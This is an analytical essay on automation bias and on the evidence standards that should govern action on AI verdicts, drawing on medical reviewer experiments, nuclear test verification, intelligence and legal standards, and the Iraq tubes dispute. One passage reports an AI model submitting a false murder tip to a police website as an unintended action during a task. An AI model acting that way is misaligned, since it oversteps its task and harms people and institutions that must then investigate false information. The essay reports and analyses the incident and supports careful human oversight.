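Automation bias is the tendency to accept automated advice and discount contrary evidence. Researchers first described it in aviation, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medicine. The review's clearest example is an experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which built trust. When a later suggestion was wrong, even the very experienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 82 to 46 per cent.

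### Experiments against the clock

In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in tissue images. Each expert judged 20 images without AI and then, after a two-week break, the same images with an AI system's estimate on the screen. For half the images in each round, a countdown limited them to ten seconds per image. An answer counted as correct if it fell on the right side of 25 per cent, a threshold used in genetic testing.

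In 38 of the 560 assisted assessments, or about 7 per cent, an expert who had been right alone switched to the wrong side after seeing wrong AI advice. In another 29, correct advice fixed an expert's mistake. The countdown made the harmful switches worse but not more common. In those cases, the experts' answers were on average 28 percentage points from the truth with the countdown and 19 without it. Across all the images, the experts moved about 54 per cent of the way towards the AI estimate with the countdown and 48 per cent without it.

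The 7 per cent figure understates how persuasive wrong advice was, because the 560 assessments include many in which the advice was right. But experts' estimates of the same image vary from day to day, and some would have switched without any advice. Everyone had AI help in the second round, so the experiment cannot separate switches caused by the advice from those caused by this variation. Removing the advice would not have helped, since the average error under the countdown was 15.3 points without AI and 12.2 with it.

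*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 trial in Pakistan with a longer deadline, in which 44 physicians had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. All had taken a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. They could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, and about 70 per cent did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. For half the physicians, the researchers had inserted errors into three of the six recommendations.

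The physicians' first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5 per cent of cases with error-free advice and 76.1 per cent with the flawed set. If both groups did equally well on the three unaltered cases, the group given flawed advice was right on about 62 per cent of the altered ones. The difference between the groups includes both the harm from bad advice and the loss of good advice, because no group worked without AI. Every group also had a deadline, so the trial does not show how much the time limit contributed.

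Time pressure may make people stick with whichever judgment came first. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), a study of AI support in emergency medicine, draws this from two earlier experiments. People in a hurry tended to keep the AI recommendation if they saw it at the start, and their own initial decision if the recommendation came later. An overseer who wants a more independent opinion should therefore ask for it before showing the verdict. The same paper cites evidence that showing the AI recommendation first may give better accuracy for the time spent, but asking for the opinion first still seems worthwhile when the verdict is an accusation and the reviewer is the only check on it.

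### What a reviewer's agreement is worth

Agreement can be misleading even when the reviewer has never seen the machine's answer. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026) had 13 family doctors in Spain hold 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. An AI assistant listened and suggested diagnoses, which the doctors could see in only some consultations. When the suggestion was wrong, doctors gave a matching diagnosis 56 per cent of the time if they could see it and 39 per cent of the time if they could not.

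The 17-point difference was not statistically significant. The 39 per cent still matters, because these doctors made the same mistake as the machine without copying it. The cases were deliberately difficult, and the same features probably misled both. Hiding the machine's verdict from reviewers prevents it from influencing them, but they can still make the same errors.

The assistant did help overall. Doctors could give up to three diagnoses per consultation, and the share of consultations with at least one correct diagnosis rose from 62 to 75 per cent, though consultations took 11 per cent longer. At least one author is affiliated with the company that makes the assistant.

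The most detailed figures on accepting and rejecting advice come from an experiment with no upper time limit. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, gave 20 cases with scans to 101 American radiologists. Some worked alone. The others saw advice from GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, in one of three formats:

| Format of the advice | Model's accuracy | Right advice rejected | Wrong advice accepted |
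|---|---|---|---|
| A diagnosis with little or no explanation | 75% | 10 to 19% | 25 to 31% |
| Five possible diagnoses, ranked | 65% (first choice) | 12 to 25% | 63 to 80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 6 to 9% | 30% |

The ranges depend on whether the accompanying explanation was correct. Each format had only four to seven cases with wrong advice, so the last column is less certain than it might seem from the number of radiologists.

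Radiologists did best with the step-by-step format, scoring 12 percentage points higher than when they worked alone. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that seeing the reasoning helped radiologists catch the model's errors. In the table, radiologists accepted wrong advice less often with the step-by-step format than with the ranked list, but about as often as with the bare diagnosis. The model was also right more often when it reasoned step by step, which accounts for part of the gain. Among cases where the model was right in every format or wrong in every format, the reasoning had no significant effect. But that comparison left out some of the cases in which the advice made the most difference, so it is not conclusive.

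An overseer can use the same figures to estimate how much weight to give a reviewer's approval. With step-by-step reasoning, radiologists agreed with about 92 per cent of correct diagnoses and 30 per cent of wrong ones, so their agreement roughly tripled the odds that a diagnosis was correct (92 / 30). With the ranked list, agreement multiplied the odds by between 0.9 and 1.4, so it was almost no evidence that a diagnosis was correct.

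A reviewer whose approval triples the odds that a verdict is right is useful when the verdict was already likely to be right, but helps little when the event is rare. If a flag for a nuclear test has a 1 per cent chance of being right, the reviewer's approval raises the chance to about 3 per cent. A second, fully independent test with 99 per cent accuracy would instead raise it from 1 per cent to 50 per cent.

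### Explanations and confidence

Other research gives little reason to rely on explanations. *From Text to Trust* (2025) tested showing people AI-written analyses alongside a model's predictions of income and reoffending. The analyses did not significantly change how accurate people were, how often they accepted wrong predictions or how often they rejected right ones. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that explanations sometimes increase trust in wrong advice, and that people defer more when an output is harder to corroborate.

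One reason may be that the explanation comes from the same system as the verdict. Spitzer and colleagues acknowledge research showing that explanations can misrepresent how a model reached its decision. A reviewer who finds the reasoning plausible may therefore have checked only the text of the explanation. An explanation is more useful if it points to evidence the reviewer can check separately, such as a station's record or the date of a photograph.

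A reviewer's confidence is also a poor guide to accuracy. In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, clinicians were right 62.5 per cent of the time when an AI tool suggested the correct diagnosis and 40 per cent when it did not. They were somewhat more confident with the tool, but their confidence did not vary with the tool's accuracy. Rosbach and colleagues found that AI help raised pathologists' average confidence from 3.3 to 3.6 on a five-point scale, and that pathologists relied more on the advice when they were more confident in their answers.

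The autism tool's developers plan to show the model's certainty score beside each suggestion. There is less evidence on the effects of showing such scores than on the effects of showing explanations. A score can help only if it is well calibrated, which is hard to establish for events as rare as nuclear tests.

### Experience and effort

Experience gives some protection against wrong AI advice. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis, decision switching*, a 2025 study of people interpreting X-rays, correct AI feedback raised accuracy by 13 percentage points. Wrong feedback lowered it by 5 points overall and by 10 among students. In *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support*, a study of ear infection diagnosis, wrong advice misled medical students the most, and doctors with at least 11 years' experience were not misled on balance.

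The task also matters. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found automation bias in nine studies and none in four. All four used experts doing work that matched their jobs, whereas many of the nine used paid online volunteers with no stake in the answer. Results from volunteers may therefore exaggerate how often a trained analyst would defer to the AI, although the pathologists and physicians described above were also doing familiar work.

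The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites an experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if doing so took extra effort, or if they held a favourable view of AI. An office that lets reviewers approve a verdict with one click but requires a written justification for rejecting it should expect too many approvals.

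Some work routines keep people from seeing certain errors. *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (2025) describes a security product that sorts suspicious emails. In normal use, it closes the emails it classifies as harmless, and analysts review only those it classifies as malicious. This saves a lot of time, but analysts never see the malicious emails that the product wrongly closes. In the trial, which involved 167 security analysts, the group that saw the product's verdicts reviewed both kinds of email. A test ban monitor would likewise need to review at least a sample of the events that a machine had dismissed, or nobody would know the machine's miss rate.

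### Judging research claims

Even experts agree much less when there is no known correct answer to check a verdict against. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether AI models can tell which of two proposals for AI safety research is better, using the preferences of experienced researchers as the standard. Four researchers scored each set of proposals separately, discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their scores.

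Estimated agreement among the researchers was only 53 per cent before discussion. It rose to 68 per cent for judgments they made with strong confidence after discussion. Some of the early disagreement had simple causes, such as one person misreading a proposal. Baig and colleagues then kept only the pairs with a clear gap in scores. Estimated agreement on the remaining 92 pairs was 77 per cent.

The best model, Claude Fable 5, chose the researchers' preferred proposal 60 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. With a margin of error of about 10 points either way, this is weak evidence that it did better than chance. Sarah Wang repeated the test with newer models in November 2026 and found no improvement. Her most striking result is in her title, *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE...*.

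The test measures agreement with experts, and experts can be wrong about which research will succeed. It also leaves out the closest calls, where an overseer would most want help.

AI systems have made faster progress where a test can show whether an idea works. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents look for ways to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in other models, including deception and flattery. The agents could test each idea by training a model for about half an hour and scoring it on public benchmarks, so nobody had to judge whether the idea sounded promising. Their best methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers who had up to eight hours each. Because the benchmarks are only stand-ins for good behaviour, Chen and colleagues also checked the methods on a separate benchmark, in longer conversations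 and on larger models.

### When checking is cheap

A verdict can be hard to reach and still easy to check. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* that one of its models had solved an old puzzle in cryptography. Widely used American encryption standards depend on seed numbers that the National Security Agency supplied without explanation, and some people suspected a hidden weakness. The model worked out in under half an hour that the numbers came from an ordinary random number generator started from a computer's clock.

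Filippo Valsorda, a cryptography engineer who had announced a bounty for the answer three years earlier, reports in *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed* (October 2026) that he reproduced the result by rerunning the generator. Nobody needed to trust the model or follow its reasoning, because they could check whether the generator produced the published numbers. Each seed is 160 bits long, so someone who tried a trillion wrong starting points would have roughly one chance in 10^36 of matching a given seed by luck. The rerun confirms where the seeds came from. This makes a deliberate weakness much less plausible, but the rerun does not test for one directly.

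Easy checks do not help much if acting on the verdict takes a lot of work. Programmers can often test a report of a software flaw by running the input that triggers it, but they still have to write a repair that does not break anything else. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, published by Infosecurity Magazine in November 2026, describes a critical review by the security firm VulnCheck of Anthropic's public list of AI-found flaws. The firm counted 217 flaws marked as fixed and 4,866 more that had gone to the software's maintainers, so about 4 per cent of the total were marked as fixed. Some of the rest may be recent reports, but the maintainers were clearly not keeping up.

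### Two cases with people at risk

In July 2026 an Anthropic model, Claude Haiku 4.5, sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. It was one of several unintended actions on real websites that Anthropic disclosed in October. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...* (October 2026), the tip was marked as spam, and the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

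The spam label limited the possible harm, but it is not evidence that anyone investigated the tip and found it false. Disproving a murder tip can take detectives a long time. Anthropic could catch this one much more easily because it could examine what its own model had sent. The police had no comparable way to check, so they depended on the company to look promptly and warn them.

The second case is much more serious, and AI's role in it is still disputed. The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026. Maven, an AI-enabled targeting system from Palantir, helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. One strike hit a school in the Iranian town of Minab and killed about 120 children. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026) describes press reports in which US officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance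 on AI. By 26 November the Pentagon had not released its findings.

Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026). Maven reportedly used Anthropic's Claude at the time. The Next Web reported in June that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude played in the strike.

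A thousand targets in a day averages one every 86 seconds, but we can't tell from this how long anyone spent on the school, because many people can review targets at once and may have prepared some of them long before. If outdated intelligence caused the mistake, a reviewer who checked the target against the same old records would have found that everything matched. Only newer information, such as a recent image, could have exposed the mistake. Knowing that a human makes the final decision is therefore not much reassurance unless we also know what that person could see and how much time they had.

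### How far the comparison with seismology holds

Seismologists can often check one another's conclusions without relying on one another's explanations, as the Norwegians did when they used their own recordings of the Kara Sea tremor. But a reviewer of an AI verdict may have only the verdict and an explanation that does not reflect how the model produced it.

How easily a verdict can be checked depends more on the question than on whether a machine answered it. The account of the cryptographic seeds was easier to check than almost any seismic verdict, even though a model's reasoning is opaque. A human analyst's conclusion based on a secret source can be as hard for outsiders to check as any model's.

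Finding known cases to test a model against is a harder problem. Nuclear tests are rare, but seismologists have records of more than a thousand of them and can set off explosions of known size to test their methods. Ellison (2026), in *Understanding AI-Enabled Outputs*, an essay for intelligence analysts, points out that many intelligence questions concern events that are unprecedented or essentially unique. There may be too little data to justify using AI on them at all, and nobody can stage secret weapons programmes to measure how often a model recognises one.

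Experiments on reviewers have the same limitation. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) describes one of the experiments closest to a military setting, in which participants had 7 or 10 seconds to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own side. The experiment varied whether the advice they received was right and how confident it sounded. But participants could work out the correct answer from the shape of the aircraft's wings and tail, and they practised with immediate feedback. An analyst deciding who was behind an attack may never find out whether trusting the machine was a mistake.

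The committees that judged the Kara Sea tremor in 1997 could not repeat their deliberations without having seen the satellite photographs, to check whether they would still have suspected a nuclear test. An agency can run this kind of check on an AI model if it keeps a copy of the model and its inputs. Rerunning the model with one piece of evidence removed at a time would show which evidence the verdict depends on, and running it on thousands of past events with known causes would show how often it fails on familiar cases.

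## How strong must the evidence be for each kind of action?

The evidence for an action should be stronger the more harm the action would do if the verdict were wrong, and the harder that harm would be to undo. A 1 per cent chance of a violation can justify collecting more data. Punishment and force need more than one kind of evidence, including evidence of who was responsible. Existing rules rarely specify a percentage. The rules written for AI mostly govern how people must check a machine's output, and the main ones have not taken effect.

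### Adequate verification

Seismologists could estimate the smallest explosion that a network would identify, but that estimate alone could not settle whether a test ban treaty was "verifiable", though politicians often spoke as if it could. Someone also had to judge how much harm an undetected test would do, how likely the other side was to cheat and how much the treaty was worth. In the late 1980s, stations outside the Soviet Union could have identified explosions there down to about 1 kiloton, if nobody tried to hide them. Two officials could accept that figure and still disagree about a complete ban if only one of them thought smaller tests were nearly useless.

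In a widely quoted 1988 definition, Paul Nitze, an arms control adviser to President Reagan, called verification effective if the United States could detect any militarily significant violation in time to respond and deny the other side the benefit. The Reagan administration preferred "effective" to the older term "adequate", which it considered too lax, but verification could still meet Nitze's definition if it missed minor violations.

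Under a standard like Nitze's, a network may be good enough even if it misses most tests. Suppose it has a 30 per cent chance of identifying each test, and a state needs ten tests to develop a new warhead. If the chances are independent, the network will identify at least one of the ten about 97 per cent of the time (1 − 0.7^10). But if the state has found a hiding method that always works, the network will miss all ten.

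The same division of work suits AI verdicts. The people who test a model can estimate how often it is right, and the overseer decides how much risk of a false alarm or a miss is acceptable for each action. The overseer should set these limits before a particular case makes one answer convenient. American officials confused the two tasks in 1988, when they called a Soviet violation "likely" because they could not verify compliance.

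### Likelihood and confidence

The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) oversees the American intelligence agencies. Its *Analytic Standards* (2015), also called Intelligence Community Directive 203, sets rules for how analysts express doubt. The directive arose partly from the failed October 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons programmes, which used confidence language without explaining it, according to the National Intelligence University. After the 2003 invasion and a fruitless search for the weapons, Congress required reviews of how well analysts convey uncertainty, and the first version of the directive followed in 2007.

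Analysts who express a likelihood must use one of these sets of terms:

| Term | Alternative | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | Remote | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely | Highly improbable | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | Improbable | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance | Roughly even odds | 45–55% |
| Likely | Probable | 55–80% |
| Very likely | Highly probable | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | Nearly certain | 95–99% |

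This scale helps prevent people from reading too much into a machine's advertised accuracy. When tests are rare, a flag from a classifier that is 99 per cent accurate can still mean there is "almost no chance" that a test took place.

Confidence is separate from likelihood and concerns the basis for a judgment, such as how much information the analyst has, how good it is and how much the judgment depends on assumptions. For example, a person can have high confidence that a fair coin has a 50 per cent chance of landing heads. ODNI forbids analysts to put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence, to avoid confusing the two.

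The amount of evidence behind a verdict affects how long an overseer should wait before acting. Suppose two verdicts both give a 70 per cent chance of an explosion, but one is based on recordings from 100 stations and the other on a recording from a single station. The single-station verdict is more likely to change a lot when another recording arrives, so the overseer has more to gain by waiting for one.

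Officials are often less careful in public. Christopher Yeaw said there was "very little possibility" that the Lop Nur tremor was anything but a single explosion, and within six days he was calling it a "probable explosion". On the directive's scale, the first phrase suggests at least a 95 per cent chance of an explosion and the second a 55 to 80 per cent chance. Yeaw broke no rule, because the directive covers written analysis rather than speeches. But an analyst who made the same change in a report would have had to explain it. Without an explanation, Yeaw's listeners could not tell whether the government had become less sure.

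Directive 203 does not link any likelihood to an action, so a policymaker who reads "likely" still has to decide whether that is enough to act on. It also tells analysts not to avoid difficult judgments just to reduce the risk of being wrong.

### Treaties and courts

American reports on treaty compliance use looser vocabulary. They have called a violation "likely", as with Soviet testing in the 1980s, or said that a country "probably" did something, as with China in 2019. In July 2014 the State Department went further and found Russia "in violation" of the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles for testing a banned cruise missile. Russia denied the violation, and the United States left the treaty in August 2019. The reports attach no percentages to these phrases, so a reader cannot tell how much stronger the evidence must be for "in violation" than for "likely".

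The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons has a team that identifies who used such weapons in Syria, based on "reasonable grounds to believe". This standard is common in international fact-finding and lower than the one for a criminal conviction. In April 2020 the team found reasonable grounds to believe that the Syrian air force had attacked the town of Ltamenah with sarin and chlorine in March 2017. A year later the member states voted 87 to 15 to suspend Syria's voting rights. Evidence that met the lower standard was therefore enough to name a government and take away some of its privileges, but the team had no power to convict anyone.

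The best-known international guidance on accusing states of cyberattacks comes from a 2015 report by United Nations experts from 20 governments. The experts agreed that accusations against states "should be substantiated" and warned that tracing an attack to a country's territory or computers may not be enough to blame its government. An AI verdict that blamed a government based only on a server's location would fall short of this guidance. But the guidance is voluntary and sets no level of proof, and British and American government lawyers have argued that states have no legal duty to publish their evidence.

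Courts have the most developed standards. In most civil cases in the United States and Britain, a claim succeeds if it is more likely than not to be true. A criminal conviction requires proof beyond reasonable doubt, which courts generally decline to express as a percentage. American police need less evidence for earlier steps. They need reasonable suspicion to stop someone briefly and probable cause to make an arrest.

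An overseer should not treat a machine's 51 per cent as equal to the civil standard of proof. A court decides that a claim is "more likely than not" after both sides have presented evidence and challenged each other's. Even a well-calibrated figure that a model produces in the first minute has not been tested in this way.

The International Court of Justice, which hears disputes between states, requires conclusive evidence for the gravest charges. On 14 April 1988 a mine damaged an American warship in the Persian Gulf, and four days later American forces responded by attacking Iranian oil platforms. The evidence that Iran had laid the mine included other mines from the area with serial numbers matching known Iranian ones. In 2003, 15 years after the attack, the court called the evidence "highly suggestive, but not conclusive" and rejected the American claim of self-defence, partly for that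 reason.

### Two people for a face match

The European Union's AI Act has a rule for systems that identify people at a distance, for example by matching a face on a street camera to a name. The organisation using the system may not act on a match until at least two people have separately verified and confirmed it, according to the European Commission's *Article 14*. They must have the necessary competence, training and authority.

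The rule does not apply yet. It was due to start in August 2026, but the European Union adopted an amendment in July that moved the date to 2 December 2027. Systems already on the market by then will be exempt unless their designs change significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless.

The two-person check also has a large exception for police, migration, border and asylum work where EU or national law considers the check disproportionate. Article 26(10), reproduced by myctrl.tools, still bars police from taking a legally harmful decision based solely on a match made after the event. The European Commission's *Recital 35* applies the same principle to live identification. Neither passage sets a standard for the additional evidence.

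The check is weaker than it may appear. The two people can belong to the same organisation, and one can be the system's operator, according to a passage of the Act reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. The rule does not require either of them to look beyond the images the machine compared. If neither does, their agreement would be a review of the same evidence rather than confirmation.

A second reviewer adds more when the two make different mistakes. Suppose each accepts 92 per cent of correct matches and 30 per cent of wrong ones, as radiologists did with an AI model's step-by-step diagnoses. If their errors are independent, both will accept about 85 per cent of correct matches and 9 per cent of wrong ones, so when both accept a match, the odds that it is right rise about ninefold. If the second reviewer always follows the first, the odds rise only about threefold. An office that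 uses this check should therefore hide each reviewer's answer from the other until both have decided.

### Machine output in American courts

In the United States, proposed Federal Rule of Evidence 707 would apply when a party presents AI output at trial without an expert witness and the same conclusion from a person would count as expert testimony. The party would have to show that the output is based on enough data and reliable methods, and that those methods were reliably applied to the case.

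The proposal has stalled. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules voted 8 to 1 in May 2025 to publish a first version, with the Justice Department dissenting, according to Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*. After public comment, the committee redrafted the rule in May 2026 but took no action to adopt it (Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, 2026). Any version was still more than three years from taking effect, according to Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026).

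The committee then scheduled an October symposium to ask whether the rule was needed, according to *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration* by LCJ, a group that represents companies and defence lawyers. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project.

Commenters disagreed about whether a rule is needed. Some saw no problem to solve yet, while the American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association said that parties were already presenting AI output without experts, especially in criminal cases.

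The draft is still useful as a list of what to ask about a machine's verdict. In an explanatory note, the committee suggests that a judge consider these points:

- whether the training data represent the people or events in the case
- whether anyone has validated the system in similar circumstances
- what records the system keeps, and whether someone else can reproduce the output
- whether evaluators independent of the developer have tested it
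- whether the other side has received enough information to challenge it

An explosion classifier would have trouble with the second point if the verdict concerned a country's first nuclear test.

The committee says that when nobody can explain a system, a judge should usually find that the party relying on it has not shown the method to be reliable. But an expert can overcome this by describing how the system learned and presenting validation studies with a low error rate. This exception seems sensible, since the experiments on reviewers give little reason to trust an explanation more than a good test. The committee also worries that nobody can cross-examine a machine, and suggests that judges warn jurors not to assume its output is reliable.

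Draft Rule 707 would require a party to show that the method is more likely than not to be reliable, but not that its verdict is more likely than not to be true. An accurate classifier might well pass even where most of its flags are false alarms. A judge applying the rule would also have to ask about the base rate, which the committee's list does not mention.

### Matching the evidence to the action

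The same European amendment sets out steps for cases against AI companies themselves. The AI Office, which enforces parts of the Act, can open an investigation when it has "reasonable grounds to suspect" a breach. It can then order the company to keep relevant data. Before it rules that the company broke the law, it must send the company its preliminary findings, and the company has a right to see the file. The office can impose a fine for the breach only after these steps. They have no percentages either, but they give the company a better chance to answer before the office does serious harm.

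The table applies the same idea more widely. The middle column lists existing rules and guidance, some of which are not yet in force or not binding. The right-hand column is inferred from those rules and from the record of test monitoring. Its percentages are starting points, which should be adjusted for how much harm each kind of mistake would do.

| Action | Existing rule or guidance | Inference for an AI verdict |
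|---|---|---|
| Collect more data | EU AI Office: "reasonable grounds to suspect" before opening an investigation | A 1% chance can be enough, if checkers have time |
| Ask privately | Test ban treaty, once in force: any matter that may cause concern about compliance | A specific event and a stated reason for suspicion; a violation need not be the likeliest explanation |
| Restrict access | EU, from December 2027: two people verify a remote biometric match before anyone acts on it | Can be below even odds if the restriction is brief and a miss would be grave; a person reviews the evidence and sets an end date |
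| Accuse publicly | UN experts: accusations "should be substantiated"; chemical weapons investigators: "reasonable grounds to believe" | "Very likely" (80% or more), including a check that uses different evidence |
| Punish | Civil courts: more likely than not; criminal courts: beyond reasonable doubt | Confirmation of both the cause and who was responsible, after the accused has had a chance to reply |
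| Use force | International Court of Justice: conclusive evidence for the gravest charges | "Almost certain", with separate confirmation of the cause, the responsible party and the target |

By this standard, governments had enough evidence to condemn North Korea within days of its 2013 test. The Kara Sea tremor justified a question to Russia but not an accusation. The public evidence about Lop Nur also justifies only a question, though American officials may have secret evidence that justifies more.

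Before using force, a government needs to check the target separately, because it can be right about its enemy and still have a wrong address on its target list. The strike on the school in Minab is the clearest example if, as press reports suggest, outdated intelligence caused it. A government under attack may have to respond before it can confirm much, but it will at least know that an attack is happening. Governments seldom have to respond that quickly to a verdict about a past event.

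### What a usable verdict contains

An overseer cannot apply any of these standards to a bare answer such as "explosion, 83 per cent". ODNI requires analysts to describe their sources, state the assumptions they rely on, assess plausible alternatives and, where appropriate, identify what would change their judgment. Together with the evidence committee's questions, this gives a reasonable minimum for a machine's verdict. For a shallow tremor, a usable verdict might contain:

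- The claim: an explosion, with a likelihood of 83 per cent. The model has not assessed whether it was nuclear or who was responsible.
- The data: recordings from six named stations, with the reason for leaving out a seventh.
- The model: its exact version and settings, with a saved copy of the inputs so that others can rerun it.
- The error rate on comparable cases: at similar magnitudes and distances, the model caught 270 of 300 explosions and wrongly flagged 20 of 2,000 earthquakes.
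- The assumed base rate: one in 20 such events is an explosion.
- The alternatives: an earthquake, a mine collapse or two events close together, with the evidence for and against each.
- What would overturn it: a depth of more than 15 kilometres or a reliable location at sea.

Readers can check the headline figure if they know the model's error rates and the base rate. The model catches 90 per cent of explosions and wrongly flags 1 per cent of earthquakes, so if one in 20 such events is an explosion (the base rate), a flag has an 83 per cent chance of being right. A reader who thinks the base rate is one in 100 would get 48 per cent from the same error rates. The two readers can then argue about the base rate, since that is what they disagree on.

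The test results and the record of the data should come from a source other than the model. A language model can write a convincing list of alternatives without having weighed any of them, and it can misstate its own error rate. The agency using the model should keep the test results itself and update them whenever the model changes, because a new version may fail on cases the old one got right.

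Secret sources make this harder, but an agency could still show the whole verdict to reviewers with security clearance, and publish the error rate and what would overturn the verdict.

### Does a high standard reward concealment?

Requiring strong evidence for an accusation gives violators a reason to destroy or hide it. A state that muffles its tests and keeps inspectors out will face fewer accusations that meet the standard than a careless one. This also weakens deterrence because, as Fred Iklé argued, a government that expects no consequences has less reason to obey. On this view, the accuser should need less proof when the accused is withholding evidence.

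Concealment is evidence of guilt, but often weak evidence. Suppose a guilty government would refuse inspectors 90 per cent of the time, and an innocent but secretive one 60 per cent. A refusal then multiplies the odds of guilt by 1.5, which raises the probability of guilt from 20 per cent to 27 per cent.

Iraq shows what can happen when analysts give concealment more weight. A presidential commission concluded in 2005 that American analysts had attributed the lack of clear evidence of banned weapons to Iraqi deception. According to the American team that searched the country after the invasion, Saddam Hussein did have something to hide, because he wanted Iran to believe that he might still have such weapons.

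A better reply is to punish obstruction separately. The EU's AI Office can impose daily penalties of up to 5 per cent of a company's average daily income or turnover to make it submit to an inspection. The office only has to prove that the company refused, which is much easier than proving what it was hiding.

A rule can also shift the burden of proof once the accuser has produced solid evidence. Under the evidence committee's draft rule on deepfakes (convincing fakes made with AI), a party who calls a recording fake would first have to present evidence of fabrication. The other side would then have to show that the recording was more likely than not genuine. Similarly, an accuser who has detected a real signal could reasonably demand records that only the accused holds, such as China's seismic recordings from June 2020.

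These remedies work only where the accused has accepted a duty to give access and someone can enforce it. No state has yet had to accept such a duty under the test ban treaty, so a careful violator could escape punishment for lack of proof. Lowering the standard of proof would catch some of these violators, but it would also punish some governments that were merely secretive and give accusers less reason to look for better evidence.

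## How should dissent from a verdict be recorded and answered?

An objection should stay attached to the verdict, specify what evidence would settle the disagreement, and get a written answer by a set date. Recording an objection is not enough if nobody has to answer it. In October 2002, American intelligence agencies included a sound objection in their estimate of Iraq's weapons, and the president received a summary of it, but nobody was required to respond before the war. A second AI model is an unreliable source of objections because different models often make the same mistakes, but it can help people find points to check.

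### Iraq's aluminium tubes

In March 2001 American agencies learned that Iraq was trying to buy high-strength aluminium tubes, and they obtained samples from a shipment seized abroad. The CIA concluded that the tubes were most likely meant as rotors for gas centrifuges, which spin uranium gas at high speed to concentrate the form used in bombs. The Department of Energy, which has most of the government's nuclear expertise, thought Iraq more likely wanted them as casings for 81-millimetre rockets. The WMD Commission's *Case Study*, the Iraq chapter of the 2005 presidential inquiry, describes the dispute in detail.

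The Energy Department's best argument was that the tubes matched a known rocket. Iraq had told inspectors in 1996 about rockets made from tubes of the same alloy and exactly the same dimensions. The tubes were too narrow for centrifuge rotors, and their walls were too thick. Iraq would have needed 10,000 to 14,000 centrifuges with these rotors to make enough uranium for one bomb a year, and a centrifuge it had built before the 1991 Gulf War could do four to five times as much work as one of them.

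The CIA thought Iraq had specified the tubes too precisely for rockets. The Energy Department answered that inexperienced engineers often demand needless precision when they copy a foreign design. It also pointed out that Iraq would have had to modify the tubes substantially to use them as rotors, which made the precision just as odd for a centrifuge.

The CIA had some reasonable replies. Every agency agreed that Iraq could make centrifuges from the tubes, and Iraq had hidden a large nuclear programme before 1991. The Army's experts on conventional weapons also said that the tubes would make poor rockets, which gave the CIA more confidence. But the Army's two main rocket analysts did not know the dimensions of Iraq's existing rocket, so their support was mistaken and did not test the CIA's view.

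A CIA officer suggested a simple check, which was to get the specifications of the Italian rocket that Iraq had copied. In early September 2002 the CIA rejected the idea as unnecessary because it had already judged that the tubes were for centrifuges. Instead, it paid contractors to spin the tubes, and then argued with the Energy Department about the results. The spin test could not have settled the question, since a tube strong enough for a centrifuge could still be a rocket casing.

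### Who saw the objection

At the meeting to agree the October 2002 estimate, the CIA and three other agencies said the tubes were for centrifuges. The Energy Department and the State Department's intelligence bureau disagreed. Two of the agencies on the CIA's side specialised in intercepted communications and satellite images, so a count of agencies said little about the engineering. The dissenters were not fully independent either. The State Department's bureau wrote that it accepted the judgment of the Energy Department's experts, according to the text on a campaigning website, Leading to War's *How did the U.S. government lead its people to war?*

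The Energy Department also weakened its own objection by agreeing that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme. It agreed partly because of reports that Iraq had sought uranium in Niger, which were based on documents that turned out to be forged. Its analyst later conceded that the department had not wanted to say otherwise just before a war. Only the State Department's intelligence bureau dissented from the overall conclusion.

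The bureau's dissent was easy to find, in a box at the end of the estimate's key judgments. *What Bush Was Told About Iraq* (Waas, 2006) reports that in early October President Bush also received a one-page summary that gave both agencies' view of the tubes. A White House official said in 2003 that Bush and his national security adviser had not read the whole estimate. The Washington Post reported in 2004 that no more than six senators had read beyond the estimate's short summary, but someone who read only the summary could still have seen the box.

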